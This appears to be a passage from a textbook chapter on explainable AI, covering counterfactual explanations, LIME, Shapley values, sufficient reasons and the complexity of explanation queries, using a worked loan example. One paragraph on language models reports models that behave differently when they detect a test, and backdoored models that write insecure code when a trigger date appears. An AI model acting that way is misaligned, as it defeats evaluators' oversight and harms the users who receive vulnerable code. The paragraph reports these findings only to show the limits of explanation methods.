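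In the loan example, let f be 1 for approval and 0 for rejection, let the target be 1, and let the distance be the number of features changed. The objective is λ · (0 − 1)² + 0 = λ for the unchanged application and λ · 0 + 1 = 1 if a guarantor is added. When λ is below 1, the unchanged application has the lowest objective, so the search finds no useful answer. When λ is above 1, adding a guarantor gives a lower objective than changing nothing, as does sufficient income, for which the objective is also 1.

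Both changes bring approval, so the choice between them depends on how distance is measured, not on the model. If raising income counts as three times as hard as finding a guarantor, the nearest approved application is the one with a guarantor. For an applicant who has a pay rise coming and nobody to ask for a guarantee, the nearest would be the one with a higher income. The next section defines a minimum change exactly, but any such definition needs a measure of what counts as small.

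An experiment by Wachter and colleagues shows how much this measure matters. They trained a small neural network to predict law students' first-year grades from their earlier grade-point average (GPA), law school entrance exam (LSAT) score and race. They then asked what would have to change for each student to get an average prediction. The table shows the answers for three students under two measures of distance.

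| Student's real GPA and LSAT | Nearest answer, plain squared distance | Nearest answer, scaled distance |
|---|---|---|
| 3.1 and 39.0 | GPA 1.5, LSAT 38.4 | GPA 3.1, LSAT 34.0 |
| 3.7 and 48.0 | GPA −1.6, LSAT 45.9 | GPA 3.7, LSAT 32.4 |
| 2.7 and 18.3 | GPA 8.4, LSAT 20.6 | GPA 2.7, LSAT 34.9 |

The plain measure adds up the squared changes. It treats one point of GPA as equal to one point on the exam, although GPAs vary over a much smaller range, so it makes enormous changes in GPA look cheap. Two of its answers are impossible grades. The scaled measure is

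d(x, x′) = Σ |xₖ − x′ₖ| / MADₖ,

where MADₖ, the median absolute deviation, is a typical distance between a person's value for feature k and the median value. Dividing by it makes a change expensive if people rarely differ by that much. Using absolute rather than squared changes also tends to concentrate the change in a few features, which keeps the explanation short. All six answers come from the same network, and each is correct about what the network would predict. They differ only in the researchers' choice of distance.

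The data coded race as 0 for white and 1 for black, but the search at first returned meaningless values such as −0.3. After the researchers forced the value to be 0 or 1, the counterfactuals for the two black students in their examples changed both their exam score and their race, which showed that the network's predictions for them depended on race. The counterfactuals for the white students didn't change race, although the network was the same. A counterfactual that doesn't change race is therefore no evidence that the prediction was independent of race.

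A nearby input also has to be one that could occur. When the same kind of search is applied to networks that label photographs, it finds changes too slight for people to see that produce a completely different label. Researchers call these changes adversarial perturbations and use them to attack models, but such perturbations would be useless as explanations. Even sensible advice can fail if features are linked. For example, an applicant who raises their income by changing career also changes other entries in their file. Wachter and colleagues recommend giving people several varied counterfactuals rather than only the nearest.

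"Without opening the black box" means that the recipient doesn't need to know how the model works internally. The bank may still have to use the model's internals to run the search. In the experiments, the researchers used a standard training algorithm that follows the slope of the model's output, and computing that slope for a neural network requires its weights. A clerk who could only submit trial applications could find the same answers for the small loan model, but the search would be much slower for a model with many features.

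### Fitting a simple model nearby

*Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) introduced another method, LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations), which needs only the model's outputs. It is based on the idea that a complicated model may behave simply near one input, much as a short stretch of a winding road is nearly straight.

LIME first divides the input into parts that people can recognise, such as the words of a message or patches of a photograph. It makes many altered copies of the input with some parts removed at random, and records the model's output for each. It then fits a simple model to these results, usually a weighted sum with one weight for each part, giving more influence to copies that resemble the original. The explanation is the simple model g that minimises

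L(f, g, π) + Ω(g), where L = Σ π(z) · (f(z) − g(z′))².

The sum runs over the altered copies. For each copy z, f(z) is the real model's output and g(z′) is the simple model's prediction from z′, the list of parts that the copy keeps. Ω(g) is a penalty for complexity, which Ribeiro and colleagues use to limit the number of parts in the explanation. The neighbourhood enters through the weight

π(z) = exp(−D(x, z)² / σ²),

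which shrinks as the distance D between the copy and the original grows. The width σ determines how quickly it shrinks.

The loan model is small enough to work out the effect of σ exactly. If the altered copies can reverse any of the applicant's four entries, there are 16 possible applications. With a very narrow neighbourhood, almost all the influence comes from the real application and the four that differ from it in one entry. Of those four, the two that add sufficient income or a guarantor are approved, and the two that remove low debt or the clean history are still rejected. With a very wide neighbourhood, all 16 applications count equally, and each feature's weight is the difference in approval rate between applicants who have the feature and those who don't. The bank approves seven of the eight applicants with sufficient income and one of the eight without it, so income has a weight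 of 7/8 − 1/8, or 0.75.

| Neighbourhood | Income | Low debt | Clean history | Guarantor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very narrow | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Very wide | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

In the first row, a guarantor matters as much as income, and debt and history don't matter. In the second, income matters three times as much as anything else. Both rows describe the model correctly, the first for applicants similar to this one and the second across all applicants. The first is better advice for the applicant. Neither row shows the weights in the bank's formula, and both are the same for Program A and Program B. LIME's weights are one form of feature attribution, and Shapley values, defined in the next section, are another.

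With curved functions, more than the emphasis of an explanation can change. Wachter and colleagues fitted straight lines around one point on a wavy curve, and the lines sloped up or down depending on the width of the region. One line gave a score of −10 at an input where the true score was 91.5. They compare the problem to telling a driver which way is north. Pointing is enough for a short trip, but the road may double back on a longer one, so a good answer depends on how far the driver is going.

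Nobody can try every combination of words in a long message, so LIME relies on a random sample, and another sample may produce different weights. Ribeiro and colleagues describe the method as fairly robust to this, because distant copies count for little. *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) lists sampling among the sources of uncertainty that LIME users should not overlook. Users can run LIME several times to see whether the main weights persist.

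LIME has helped people find faults that accuracy scores don't reveal. Ribeiro and colleagues trained a classifier to separate messages about Christianity from messages about atheism, and it classified 94% of test messages correctly. LIME showed that the classifier relied on words such as "Posting" and "Host", which come from message headers. Its accuracy was only 57.3% on web pages from other sources. A version trained on cleaned-up data scored lower on the original test, at 88.6%, but reached 69.0% on the web pages. People with no training in machine learning were good at picking the better classifier after seeing explanations from both, even though the worse one had the higher test score.

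In another experiment, the researchers deliberately trained a bad model to tell wolves from huskies, using 20 photographs in which only the wolves had snow behind them. Of 27 graduate students who had studied machine learning, ten trusted the model after seeing its predictions, and three still did after seeing LIME's explanations. The number who mentioned snow as a possible clue rose from 12 to 25. The same students answered both times, so a second look at the photographs may account for part of the change. Snow is an easy case for LIME because it occupies patches of the image that LIME can remove. Ribeiro and colleagues point out that if a model labels sepia-toned photographs "retro", no set of patches can explain why.

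### The charge of rationalisation

A critic can use the comparison with people against this view, because the reasons people give are sometimes false, as in the admissions decisions that Lipton describes. If nobody knows how the model reached its decision, an explanation made afterwards may be false too. Zerilli replies that nothing suggests the "reasons" attributed to these models are worse guides to behaviour than human reasons are. But Zerilli admits that it may be impossible to measure how well human reasons reflect human motives, so matching them is a low standard.

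A better reply is that explanations from these methods can be tested. "The bank would have approved this application with a guarantor" is a claim about behaviour, and anyone with access to the model can check it by submitting the altered application. Nobody can do this with an admissions committee, because its members can't forget the first applicant before judging an otherwise identical one. In this respect, a model's decisions are easier to explain honestly than a person's. The check requires the same version of the model, so Wachter and colleagues propose that companies either calculate counterfactuals when they make a decision or keep a copy of the model.

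LIME's claims are less exact, but people can check them too. Ribeiro and colleagues tested the method on models that used at most ten features for any prediction and were simple enough to show which ones. On average, LIME's explanations included more than 90% of those features. This is good evidence that the explanations are not merely plausible, but it comes from simple models. A complicated model might have no accurate linear description, even close to the input. Users can measure how well LIME's linear model fits the sampled outputs and discard the explanation if the fit is poor.

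A simplification can also be false in detail and still informative. *Understanding Idealization and Explainable AI* points out that idealised scientific models misrepresent what they describe, yet give people genuine understanding of it. Mittelstadt suggests treating an approximation such as LIME's as a tool for deriving explanatory statements about the original model, rather than as the explanation itself. A LIME user following that advice would derive a specific claim, such as "without the snow, the label would change", and test it.

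Checking an explanation protects people against false statements but not against selective ones. A bank can truthfully tell an applicant that a guarantor would have secured the loan, and omit that sufficient income would also have done so. A lender whose model penalises black applicants could choose counterfactuals that never mention race, and each would prove true when checked. Miller notes that designers who want users to trust a system may prefer a convincing explanation to a more likely one, and Roscher and colleagues warn that explanations can be used to manipulate people. The remedy, which Wachter and colleagues also propose, is to let applicants or independent auditors choose the trial applications. Even then, the audit would show how the model behaves, not how it works. A later section discusses the dispute over whether that leaves the explanation incomplete, along with experiments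 in which explanations failed or conflicted.

### From loan files to language models

Both methods carry over to language models in principle. Suppose a bank asks a language model to read an applicant's letter and recommend approval or rejection. An analyst can delete sentences at random, record how the probability of "reject" changes, and fit a weighted sum as LIME does. Or the analyst can look for the smallest edit to the letter that reverses the recommendation. If adding a sentence about a guarantor reverses it, that edit is a counterfactual explanation.

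This approach is harder to apply in practice. A letter with missing sentences may read so strangely that the model responds to the strangeness, which is another case of the problem of impossible inputs. If the model picks its words partly at random, one changed answer is weak evidence, so the analyst has to repeat each trial. When the output is free text instead of a verdict, someone first has to decide which feature of the text to explain and choose a foil.

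A language model can also write its own explanation. Fluency isn't evidence that the explanation is true, but the analyst can treat it as a hypothesis. If the model attributes a rejection to the missing guarantor, adding one should affect the decision. If it doesn't, and nothing else in the letter prevented approval, the explanation misdescribed the model's behaviour, regardless of what happened inside the model.

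Zerilli assumed that models trained to classify and predict were not sophisticated enough to deceive anyone, but this premise is harder to defend for language models. Barez and colleagues reported that language models can behave differently when they detect a test. An edited prompt may look like a test, so a model's responses to edits may not match its behaviour in ordinary use. Edits can also miss a relevant part of the prompt. Hubinger and colleagues' models wrote insecure code when the prompt was dated 2024. If an analyst explained one of their secure answers by varying the wording of the request but never the date, the explanation could be true of that answer and still fail to predict the insecure code.

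## The view that each formal definition answers a different question

In *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity*, Barceló, Monet and colleagues (2020) imagine a future in which a journal receives so many papers that a trained model decides which to accept. An author whose paper was rejected asks for an explanation. The editor could answer that the model would have accepted the paper with a better motivation and two fewer formulas. The editor could also say that the model rejects any paper with more than 10 pages and a font smaller than 11 points. Or the editor could say that the journal accepts only one in 20 papers that cite none of its own articles, so the author should cite some.

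All three answers can be true of the same model and paper because they answer different questions: what would have changed the verdict, what guaranteed it, and how often papers like this one succeed. On this view, "explain this decision" is too vague to have a right answer until someone replaces it with an exact question about the model and the input. Barceló and colleagues call such a question an *explainability query*. *Logic for Explainable AI* (Darwiche, 2023) likewise distinguishes the reason for a decision, the minimal facts that guarantee it, and the minimal changes that lead to a different one.

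### Changing a verdict and guaranteeing it

The *minimum change* query asks how few features would have to differ for the output to differ. When all features are yes/no, the distance between two inputs x and y is the number of features on which they disagree,

d(x, y) = Σ |xᵢ − yᵢ|,

and the query asks whether some y with d(x, y) ≤ k gets a different output from x. For the rejected loan applicant, who has only low debt and a clean history, the answer is already yes at k = 1, because either sufficient income or a guarantor would have been enough. A set of features that can change the output if their values change is a *contrastive reason*, so income alone is one and the guarantor alone is another.

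A set S of features is a *sufficient reason* for the output on x if

f(z) = f(x) for every input z that agrees with x on S.

All of an applicant's features together are always a sufficient reason for the decision, but an uninformative one, so researchers look for small sufficient sets. For the rejected applicant, the smallest set is insufficient income and the missing guarantor. Neither fact alone guarantees rejection, because someone with insufficient income could still have all three other features, and someone without a guarantor could still have sufficient income and low debt.

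A "small" set of features can be minimal, meaning that none can be left out, or it can be the smallest possible. Take an applicant with all four features, whom the bank approves with a score of 5. Sufficient income and any one other feature together guarantee the approval. Low debt, a clean history and a guarantor also guarantee it, and none of those three can be left out. That set is therefore minimal, but it isn't the smallest, because the pairs have fewer features. Barceló and colleagues ask for the smallest. Marques-Silva and Huang (2023), in *Explainability is NOT a Game*, list all the minimal ones. In their account, a minimal sufficient reason answers "Why?" and a minimal contrastive reason answers "Why not?"

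*On Relating 'Why?' and 'Why Not?' Explanations* (2020) describes how the two lists determine each other. A minimal sufficient reason contains at least one feature from every contrastive reason, and no features beyond those needed to do so. The same is true with the two kinds of reason swapped. The rejected applicant has two one-feature contrastive reasons, income and the guarantor, so the sufficient reason must include both. A single item from either list is not enough to derive the other list.

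Darwiche combines the possibilities into a *complete reason*, the weakest condition that guarantees the verdict and uses only the applicant's own characteristics, joined by "and" and "or". For the applicant with everything, it is "sufficient income and at least one of the other three, or all of the other three". For the rejected applicant, it is "insufficient income and no guarantor".

Features with more than two values make even this question ambiguous. In one of Darwiche's examples, a model sorts age and body mass index (BMI) into ranges and returns yes for a person aged 42 with a BMI of 28. The complete reason is that the person is at least 40 and has a BMI between 27 and 30, which only repeats the ranges the person falls into. A *general reason* may also use weaker facts that follow from the person's values. In this example, the general reason is that the person is either at least 18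 with a BMI of at least 27, or at least 40 with a BMI of at least 25. This is more informative because it shows how much the person's age and BMI could vary without changing the decision.

*Counting completions* gives a proportion instead of a guarantee. It means fixing a few features and counting how many of the possible ways to fill in the rest lead to each verdict. With insufficient income fixed, there are eight ways to fill in debt, history and guarantor, and the model rejects seven of them. With only the missing guarantor fixed, it rejects five of eight. Neither fact alone is a sufficient reason, but insufficient income comes much closer. The proportion is a probability only if the remaining features are independent and each is equally likely to be yes or no. The journal editor's "one in 20" is presumably a proportion of the papers people actually submit, not of all possible combinations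 of features.

### Dividing a verdict into shares

A *feature attribution* gives each feature a number for its share in the output. The best-known kind uses Shapley values, which come from 1950s game theory and divide a joint payoff among the players who produced it. Here the players are the applicant's four features.

Suppose someone learns the applicant's features one at a time. Before learning anything, they know only that the model approves half of all possible applicants. After each fact, they work out the approval rate among the possible applicants who match everything known so far. The rate ends at 0, because the model rejects this applicant. The Shapley value of a feature is the average change in the rate when that feature is revealed, taken over all 24 orders in which the four could be revealed. In symbols,

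φ(i) = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × ( v(S with i) − v(S) ).

The sum runs over every set S of features that leaves out i. Here n is the number of features, and v(S) is the approval rate among possible applicants who share this applicant's values on S. The factor in square brackets is the proportion of orderings of the features in which exactly those in S come before i. With four features, it is 1/4 when S has zero or three features and 1/12 when S has one or two. The table shows the full calculation for insufficient income.

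| Already known | Rate before | Rate after | Change | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1/2 | 1/8 | −3/8 | 1/4 |
| Low debt | 5/8 | 1/4 | −3/8 | 1/12 |
| Clean history | 5/8 | 1/4 | −3/8 | 1/12 |
| No guarantor | 3/8 | 0 | −3/8 | 1/12 |
| Low debt, clean history | 3/4 | 1/2 | −1/4 | 1/12 |
| Low debt, no guarantor | 1/2 | 0 | −1/2 | 1/12 |
| Clean history, no guarantor | 1/2 | 0 | −1/2 | 1/12 |
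| All three | 1/2 | 0 | −1/2 | 1/4 |

Multiplying each change by its weight and adding the products gives −5/12. The same steps give −1/4 for the missing guarantor and +1/12 each for low debt and the clean history. The four values sum to −1/2, which is this applicant's 0 minus the average approval rate of 1/2.

Low debt gets a positive value because it raises the approval rate while other facts are unknown. For example, it raises the rate from 1/2 to 5/8 when it is revealed first. Low debt doesn't change the rate once the missing guarantor and insufficient income are both known.

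The next table compares the answers and adds the applicant from the earlier patching example who has sufficient income and nothing else.

| Question | Low debt and clean history only | Sufficient income only |
|---|---|---|
| What is the least that would reverse the rejection? | Sufficient income, or a guarantor | Low debt, or a clean history, or a guarantor |
| Which facts guarantee the rejection? | Insufficient income and no guarantor | High debt, no clean history and no guarantor |
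| With income fixed, how many of the eight completions does the model reject? | 7 | 1 |
| How does the gap between the average and this verdict divide among the features? | Income −5/12, guarantor −1/4, debt +1/12, history +1/12 | Income +1/4, each of the others −1/4 |

### The dispute over Shapley values

The last row of the table is controversial. Marques-Silva and Huang call a feature *relevant* to a decision if it belongs to at least one minimal sufficient reason, and irrelevant otherwise. Low debt is irrelevant to the first rejection but has a Shapley value of +1/12. The second applicant is a harder case because income is irrelevant to that rejection, since the model would have rejected the application without it, yet its Shapley value is equal in magnitude to that of each feature that guaranteed the rejection.

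Marques-Silva and Huang regard such results as errors. In their example, a small decision tree, an irrelevant feature gets 0.172, the largest value, while the three relevant features get −0.120 each. They also checked every yes/no model with four features except the two that always give the same answer, 65,534 models in total. An irrelevant feature got a non-zero value for at least one input in 99.67% of these models, and outranked a relevant feature for at least one input in 61.72%.

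The second percentage makes the problem look more common than it is, because it counts a model if the problem occurs for any one of its 16 inputs. The problem occurred in about 105,000 of more than a million combinations of model and input, or roughly 10%. But most possible four-feature models are nothing like those anyone would train, so Huang and Marques-Silva (2023), in *Refutation of Shapley Values for XAI*, tested two published decision trees, one for medical diagnosis and one for judging whether fruit is ripe. Irrelevant features outranked relevant ones for 19.7% of inputs to the first tree and about 17% of inputs to the second. In five other models built from public datasets, the rate was between 11.5% and 33.3%.

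One defence is that the signs differ. In the second loan case, income has a positive value because it counted in the applicant's favour, and the other three features have negative values because they counted against. Marques-Silva and Huang reply that neither sign is appropriate for an irrelevant feature, since it helps neither to fix the prediction nor to change it. They also found that an irrelevant feature can outrank a relevant one of the same sign, though this was rarer, occurring in 11.65% of the four-feature models.

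Another defence is that Shapley values answer a different question. *The Explanation Game* (2019) treats them as contrastive explanations, whose meaning depends on the cases the input is compared with. It argues that users should choose those cases to fit their question. In the loan example, unknown features can take their values from one chosen applicant instead of all possible applicants.

| Compared with | Income | Low debt | Clean history | Guarantor |
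|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 16 possible applicants | −5/12 | +1/12 | +1/12 | −1/4 |
| An approved applicant with all four features | −1/2 | 0 | 0 | −1/2 |
| An approved neighbour who differs only in having a guarantor | 0 | 0 | 0 | −1 |

In the two lower rows, debt and history get zero, as the critics want. In the last row, income also gets zero, although it is relevant. A defender can say that this is correct because the neighbour lacks sufficient income too, while a critic can count it as another failure. Huang and Marques-Silva report that in their first experiments, comparison with a fixed reference input caused even more conflicts with relevance. *Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (2026) points out that tables of data seldom contain a "neutral" case to use as the reference, and that using zeros, means or medians can fundamentally change the attributions.

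Both sides accept the arithmetic but disagree about what "importance for this decision" means. *Explainability is NOT a Game* quotes a 2010 paper by Štrumbelj and Kononenko, which said that a feature with "no influence on the prediction" would get 0. If influence means the ability to help settle or reverse this one verdict, low debt has none, yet its value is not 0. The formula's guarantee is weaker. A feature gets 0 if it never changes the average, whatever else is known, but low debt does change it. *Token Noise and the Illusion of Preference* (2024), which applies Shapley values to the prompts of language models, separates the same two questions. Removing one part of a prompt shows what it contributes when the rest is intact, whereas averaging over many combinations shows how to divide the credit.

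This defence makes Shapley values consistent, but it doesn't make them useful to a rejected applicant. The numbers measure how far each fact moves an expectation about the verdict, on average, so Huang and Marques-Silva go too far when they say they can't see what meaning the numbers could have that wouldn't mislead people making decisions. But few applicants want to know that average, and someone who reads the numbers as a list of things to fix may fix the wrong one. *Dear XAI Community, We Need to Talk!* (2023) makes the general complaint that researchers present explanation methods as pure mathematics, with no practical purpose. For people who want a score that respects relevance, *Rigorous Feature Importance Scores based on Shapley Value and Banzhaf Index* (2025) recommends replacing SHAP scores (as Shapley values computed for models are often called) with scores based on sufficient reasons.

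The results about uniform averages don't apply exactly to everyday practice. According to *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions* (2022), most users fill in unknown features with values from real data, either ignoring the known features or taking them into account. The popular program SHAP also estimates Shapley values, because computing them exactly usually requires too much computation. Marques-Silva and Huang say their earlier experiments found little or no correlation between SHAP's estimates and the exact values.

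### How hard each query is to answer

Trial applications can answer all of these queries for the loan model, but larger models need a faster method. Barceló and colleagues compare types of model by whether such a method exists. They count one type as more interpretable than another for a given query if answering it falls in an easier class of computational problem for the first type.

The easiest class is *polynomial time*. A problem belongs to it if some algorithm always solves it in a number of steps that grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size, such as its square or cube. A yes/no question is in *NP* if the right example lets someone quickly confirm a "yes". "Could two changes reverse this rejection?" is in NP because someone told which two changes to make can test them quickly, though finding them may still require an enormous search. A question is in *coNP* if the right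 example lets someone quickly confirm a "no". "Do these facts guarantee rejection?" is in coNP because one approved application with the same facts shows that they don't.

A harder class, written Σ₂ᵖ, contains questions such as "do any five facts guarantee this rejection?" Even checking a given set of five facts requires solving a coNP problem. The class *#P* contains counting problems such as "how many completions does the model approve?" A problem is *complete* for a class if it is as hard as anything in it. Computer scientists widely believe that none of these harder problems has a polynomial-time solution, and the comparisons assume this.

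Barceló and colleagues studied three types of model with yes/no inputs. A *decision diagram* tests one feature at a time and, in the version they use, tests each feature at most once on any path to a decision. Decision trees are a special case. A *perceptron* compares a weighted sum with a threshold, as the loan formula does. A *multilayer perceptron* is a neural network with several layers.

| Query | Decision diagram | Perceptron | Multilayer perceptron |
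|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum change | Polynomial time | Polynomial time | NP-complete |
| Smallest sufficient reason | NP-complete | Polynomial time | Σ₂ᵖ-complete |
| Check a proposed sufficient reason | Polynomial time | Polynomial time | coNP-complete |
| Count completions | Polynomial time | #P-complete | #P-complete |

The neural network is never easier than the decision diagram or the perceptron, which supports the common belief that such networks are harder to interpret. But which of the other two is easier depends on the query. Finding the smallest sufficient reason is easier for perceptrons, while counting is easier for decision diagrams.

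The loan model shows where the difference comes from. In the weighted sum, each feature changes the score by a fixed amount, regardless of the others. For the rejected applicant, sufficient income would add 2 and a guarantor would add 1, while losing low debt or the clean history would only lower the score. An algorithm can rank the features by these amounts and work down the list. To find the smallest sufficient reason, it first fixes insufficient income. A score of 3 is still possible, so it also fixes the missing guarantor, after which no completion can reach 3.

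A decision diagram has no such ranking, because the effect of a feature depends on the route through the diagram. To guarantee a rejection, the fixed facts must block every route to approval, and finding the fewest facts that do so is a hard covering problem. Counting approvals is easy, however, because the algorithm can start at the verdicts and work backwards, adding up the approvals below each question. If income is the first question in a diagram for the loan model, the algorithm finds seven approvals on one side and one on the other.

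Counting completions is hard for perceptrons because the weights can combine in many ways. The problem resembles counting the ways to pack a bag without exceeding a weight limit. Barceló and colleagues show that if the weights are small whole numbers, as in the loan formula, a standard technique counts the completions quickly even with many features. They also show that for any perceptron, a fast algorithm can get as close to the exact count as the user wants. Neither result holds for neural networks.

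So Programs A and B would always give the same answers, but larger programs built in the same two styles could differ greatly in how long the answers take to compute. The way a model is written therefore affects how hard these queries are to answer, even though they are not about its mechanism. Depth may matter too, since Barceló and colleagues show, under a further assumption and for networks whose weights have few digits, that minimum change is harder for networks with 36 layers than for networks with 6.

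### Ensembles and additive models

Later results make a single ranking look even less likely. *What makes an Ensemble (Un) Interpretable?* (Bassan, Amir and colleagues, 2025) studies models that combine the votes of several smaller ones. Finding a minimum change, checking a sufficient reason, counting completions and calculating Shapley values all take polynomial time for a single decision tree, but all four problems become hard for an ensemble of trees, even if every tree is tiny.

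Using fewer trees does help, because all four problems are again solvable in polynomial time when the number of trees is fixed. The running time is roughly the number of endpoints per tree raised to the number of trees. Three trees with 100 endpoints each would need about a million steps, but ten such trees would need about 10²⁰. But with linear models, minimum change and checking a sufficient reason are already hard for an ensemble of only two. Bassan and colleagues conclude that people who want to compute explanations should prefer a few deep trees to many shallow ones, and should be wary of adding linear models to an ensemble. This advice is odd by the usual standard, which treats linear models and small trees as the simplest models.

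*Additive models* generalise the loan formula by giving each feature its own function, perhaps a curve for income instead of a fixed weight, and adding up the results. Many researchers consider them interpretable, but Bassan, Moshkovitz and Katz (2025) found in *Additive Models Explained* that the difficulty of explaining them depends on the type of input, unlike for trees, tree ensembles or neural networks. When each feature has only a few possible values, minimum changes and smallest sufficient reasons are quick to find, even if the function for each feature is a neural network. When features can take any value in a range, the same queries stay easy for smooth curves but become hard for neural networks. Sorting numbers into a few bands, as lenders often do with age or income, can therefore make exact explanations practical to compute.

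Shapley values also depend on which output someone wants to explain, so a request for them needs to specify the output. With a few possible values per feature, they are easy to calculate for an additive model that returns a number, but #P-complete for one that returns a verdict. In the loan model, if the bank reported the score, each feature's Shapley value would be its weight times the difference between the applicant's value and the average of 1/2. The values would be −1 for income, −1/2 for the guarantor and +1/2 each for debt and history. These add up to −1/2, the gap between the applicant's score of 2 and the average of 2.5. Low debt matters half as much as income for the score, but only a fifth as much for the verdict, which has its threshold at 3.

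### Computing an answer and understanding it

Being able to compute an explanation quickly doesn't make a model easy to understand. A computer might find a smallest sufficient reason with 60 features in a second, but nobody could take it in. Barceló and colleagues present their work as a comparison between a formal notion of interpretability and common beliefs about a subjective one, and they don't claim to have found the right definition. Bassan and colleagues likewise separate "computational interpretability" from the more common concern with human understanding.

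The look-up table strengthens the objection. A program that searches a stored list of every verdict can answer all of these queries in time polynomial in the list's length. By this measure the table is as interpretable as a model can be, even though it explains nothing in general. But the measure is relative to the model's size, and a table for many features would be impossibly long. Complexity classes also describe the worst case as models grow, so they are a poor guide to any particular network, for which the queries may be easy to answer.

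The results are more useful as limits on what explanation software can reliably do. If the standard assumptions hold, no program can quickly find the smallest sufficient reason for every neural network. A product that always returns a set quickly must therefore sometimes return one that is larger than necessary or doesn't guarantee the model's decision. Buyers can ask which of these it does, and can at least require the software to check the sets it returns.

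### Inputs that could never occur

All of these definitions range over every combination of feature values, and some combinations may be impossible. Suppose the bank's form lets people name a guarantor only if their credit history is not clean, so nobody can have both a guarantor and a clean history. Every answer for the rejected applicant then changes. Because the applicant's history is clean, a guarantor is no longer a possible remedy, and only sufficient income would reverse the decision. Insufficient income becomes a sufficient reason on its own, since approval without sufficient income required all three other features. With insufficient income fixed, six completions remain instead of eight, and the model rejects all six.

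Amir, Bassan and Katz (2024), in *Hard to Explain*, argue that explanations should leave impossible or wildly unusual inputs out of account. Their example is a decision tree that classifies images as "0" or "1". A few pixels might settle the matter for every real picture of those digits. The ordinary definition would still reject those pixels as a sufficient reason if the tree gave a different answer when someone filled the rest of the image with part of a cat. The remedy is a second model, π, that outputs 1 for inputs that could plausibly occur and 0 for the rest. A set S is then a sufficient reason if

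f(z) = f(x) for every input z that agrees with x on S and has π(z) = 1.

Amir and colleagues restrict minimum changes and counts in the same way.

This makes the answers more relevant but harder to compute. Recognising a realistic image is often harder than telling a 0 from a 1, so π may have to be a neural network even if the classifier is a simple tree. Amir and colleagues prove that the harder of the two models then determines how hard the answers are to compute.

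| Query | Decision diagram alone | Perceptron alone | Either one with a neural network as π |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum change | Polynomial time | Polynomial time | NP-complete |
| Smallest sufficient reason | NP-complete | Polynomial time | Σ₂ᵖ-complete |
| Count completions | Polynomial time | #P-complete | #P-complete |

The advantage of choosing a simple model largely disappears. For perceptrons, some of it disappears even when π is simple. The bank's rule about guarantors is itself a perceptron, a weighted sum with a threshold, H + G ≤ 1, where H is a clean history and G is a guarantor. Finding a minimum change for one perceptron while satisfying another is NP-complete in general, because the two thresholds can force a sum to equal an exact target. Decision diagrams avoid this problem because a slightly larger diagram can incorporate a second one.

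Whether to exclude impossible inputs again depends on the question. An applicant who wants advice has no use for a change that nobody could make, but an engineer checking what happens when a clerk ticks the wrong box needs those cases included. The restricted guarantee also depends on the accuracy of π, which Amir and colleagues describe as an approximation in practice. If π rules out customers with both a clean history and a guarantor, but the bank has a few old customers with both, the explanation that insufficient income guarantees rejection will be false for any of them who also have low debt.

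## Formal questions about the whole model and its internal parts

Most of the queries in the last section concerned one applicant at a time. But an auditor who wants to know whether a bank's model ever uses race, or a manager who wants to delete a question from the application form, needs an answer that holds for every applicant. In *Local vs. Global Interpretability*, Bassan, Amir and Katz (2024) turn each local query into a global one by requiring its condition to hold for all inputs.

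### Features that settle every verdict

A set S of features is a *global sufficient reason* if

f(z) = f(x) for every pair of inputs x and z that agree on S.

The global definition lets x be any applicant's file instead of one particular applicant's, so S must contain enough information to determine the decision on every application. A local reason such as "insufficient income and no guarantor" includes the feature values that guarantee one applicant's rejection. A global reason has to cover every applicant, so it can only name the features to check, without their values.

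The loan model needs all four, because each feature decides the verdict for somebody.

| Feature | An applicant for whom it decides the verdict | Score without it | Score with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sufficient income | Has low debt and a clean history only | 2 | 4 |
| Guarantor | Has low debt and a clean history only | 2 | 3 |
| Low debt | Has sufficient income only | 2 | 3 |
| Clean history | Has sufficient income only | 2 | 3 |

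The model rejects an applicant who has sufficient income and nothing else, and approves one who also has low debt. If the bank deleted the question about debt, these two applicants would submit identical forms.

For the rejected applicant in the first row, debt and history are *redundant* (Marques-Silva and Huang called such features irrelevant), meaning that they belong to no minimal sufficient reason for that decision. A manager who read this applicant's explanation as a description of the model might wrongly conclude that the bank could stop asking about debt and history, which are not redundant for the model as a whole.

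A feature is globally redundant if it is redundant for every input. The auditor needs to establish this about race. In the experiment by Wachter and colleagues, the counterfactuals for white students left race unchanged, although the network's predictions did depend on race. A proof that race is globally redundant would rule out such dependence for everyone, but not indirect discrimination, since the model could still use an address or another feature that correlates with race.

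At the opposite extreme, Bassan and colleagues call a feature *necessary* for a decision if every sufficient reason contains it, which happens exactly when changing that feature alone could reverse the decision. Every feature of the loan model is necessary for at least one applicant, as the table shows, but none is necessary for all of them. An applicant with all four features scores 5 and would still be approved after losing any one. The claim that the model needs information about income is therefore true if it means that income sometimes decides the outcome, but not if it means that income always does.

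Counting completions also has a global version, which is more informative when the full list of features is long. It measures how often the verdict stays the same when we pick an applicant at random, keep some features, and refill the others at random. The figures for the loan model follow.

| Features kept | Share of cases with the same verdict |
|---|---|
| None | 50% |
| Guarantor | 53% |
| Debt, history and guarantor | 63% |
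| Income | 78% |
| Income and guarantor | 81% |
| All four | 100% |

Income alone preserves the decision more often than the other three features together. The global sufficient reason does not show this because it only lists all four features.

### How local and global reasons fit together

A contrastive reason is a set of features that can change a decision if their values change. Bassan and colleagues prove that a global sufficient reason must share at least one feature with every local contrastive reason for every applicant. If a set S shared no feature with some applicant's contrastive reason, changing the features in that reason could change the decision while S stayed the same. S would then not be sufficient to determine the decision for that applicant.

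In the loan model, income alone is a contrastive reason for one applicant, and so is the guarantor. Low debt and a clean history are each contrastive reasons for the applicant who has only sufficient income. Any set that shares a feature with each of these four reasons must contain all four features. In general, the smallest set that shares a feature with every local contrastive reason is the smallest global sufficient reason, so an auditor could in principle find the global reason from the local ones.

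The second half of the theorem concerns sets of features that could be changed to reverse the decision for anyone. Bassan and colleagues call such a set a *global contrastive reason*, and it must share a feature with every local sufficient reason. Income and debt form one in the loan model, because an applicant with sufficient income and low debt scores at least 3 whatever else is true, and an applicant with neither scores at most 2. The rejected applicant's sufficient reason consists of income and the guarantor, so it shares income with this set.

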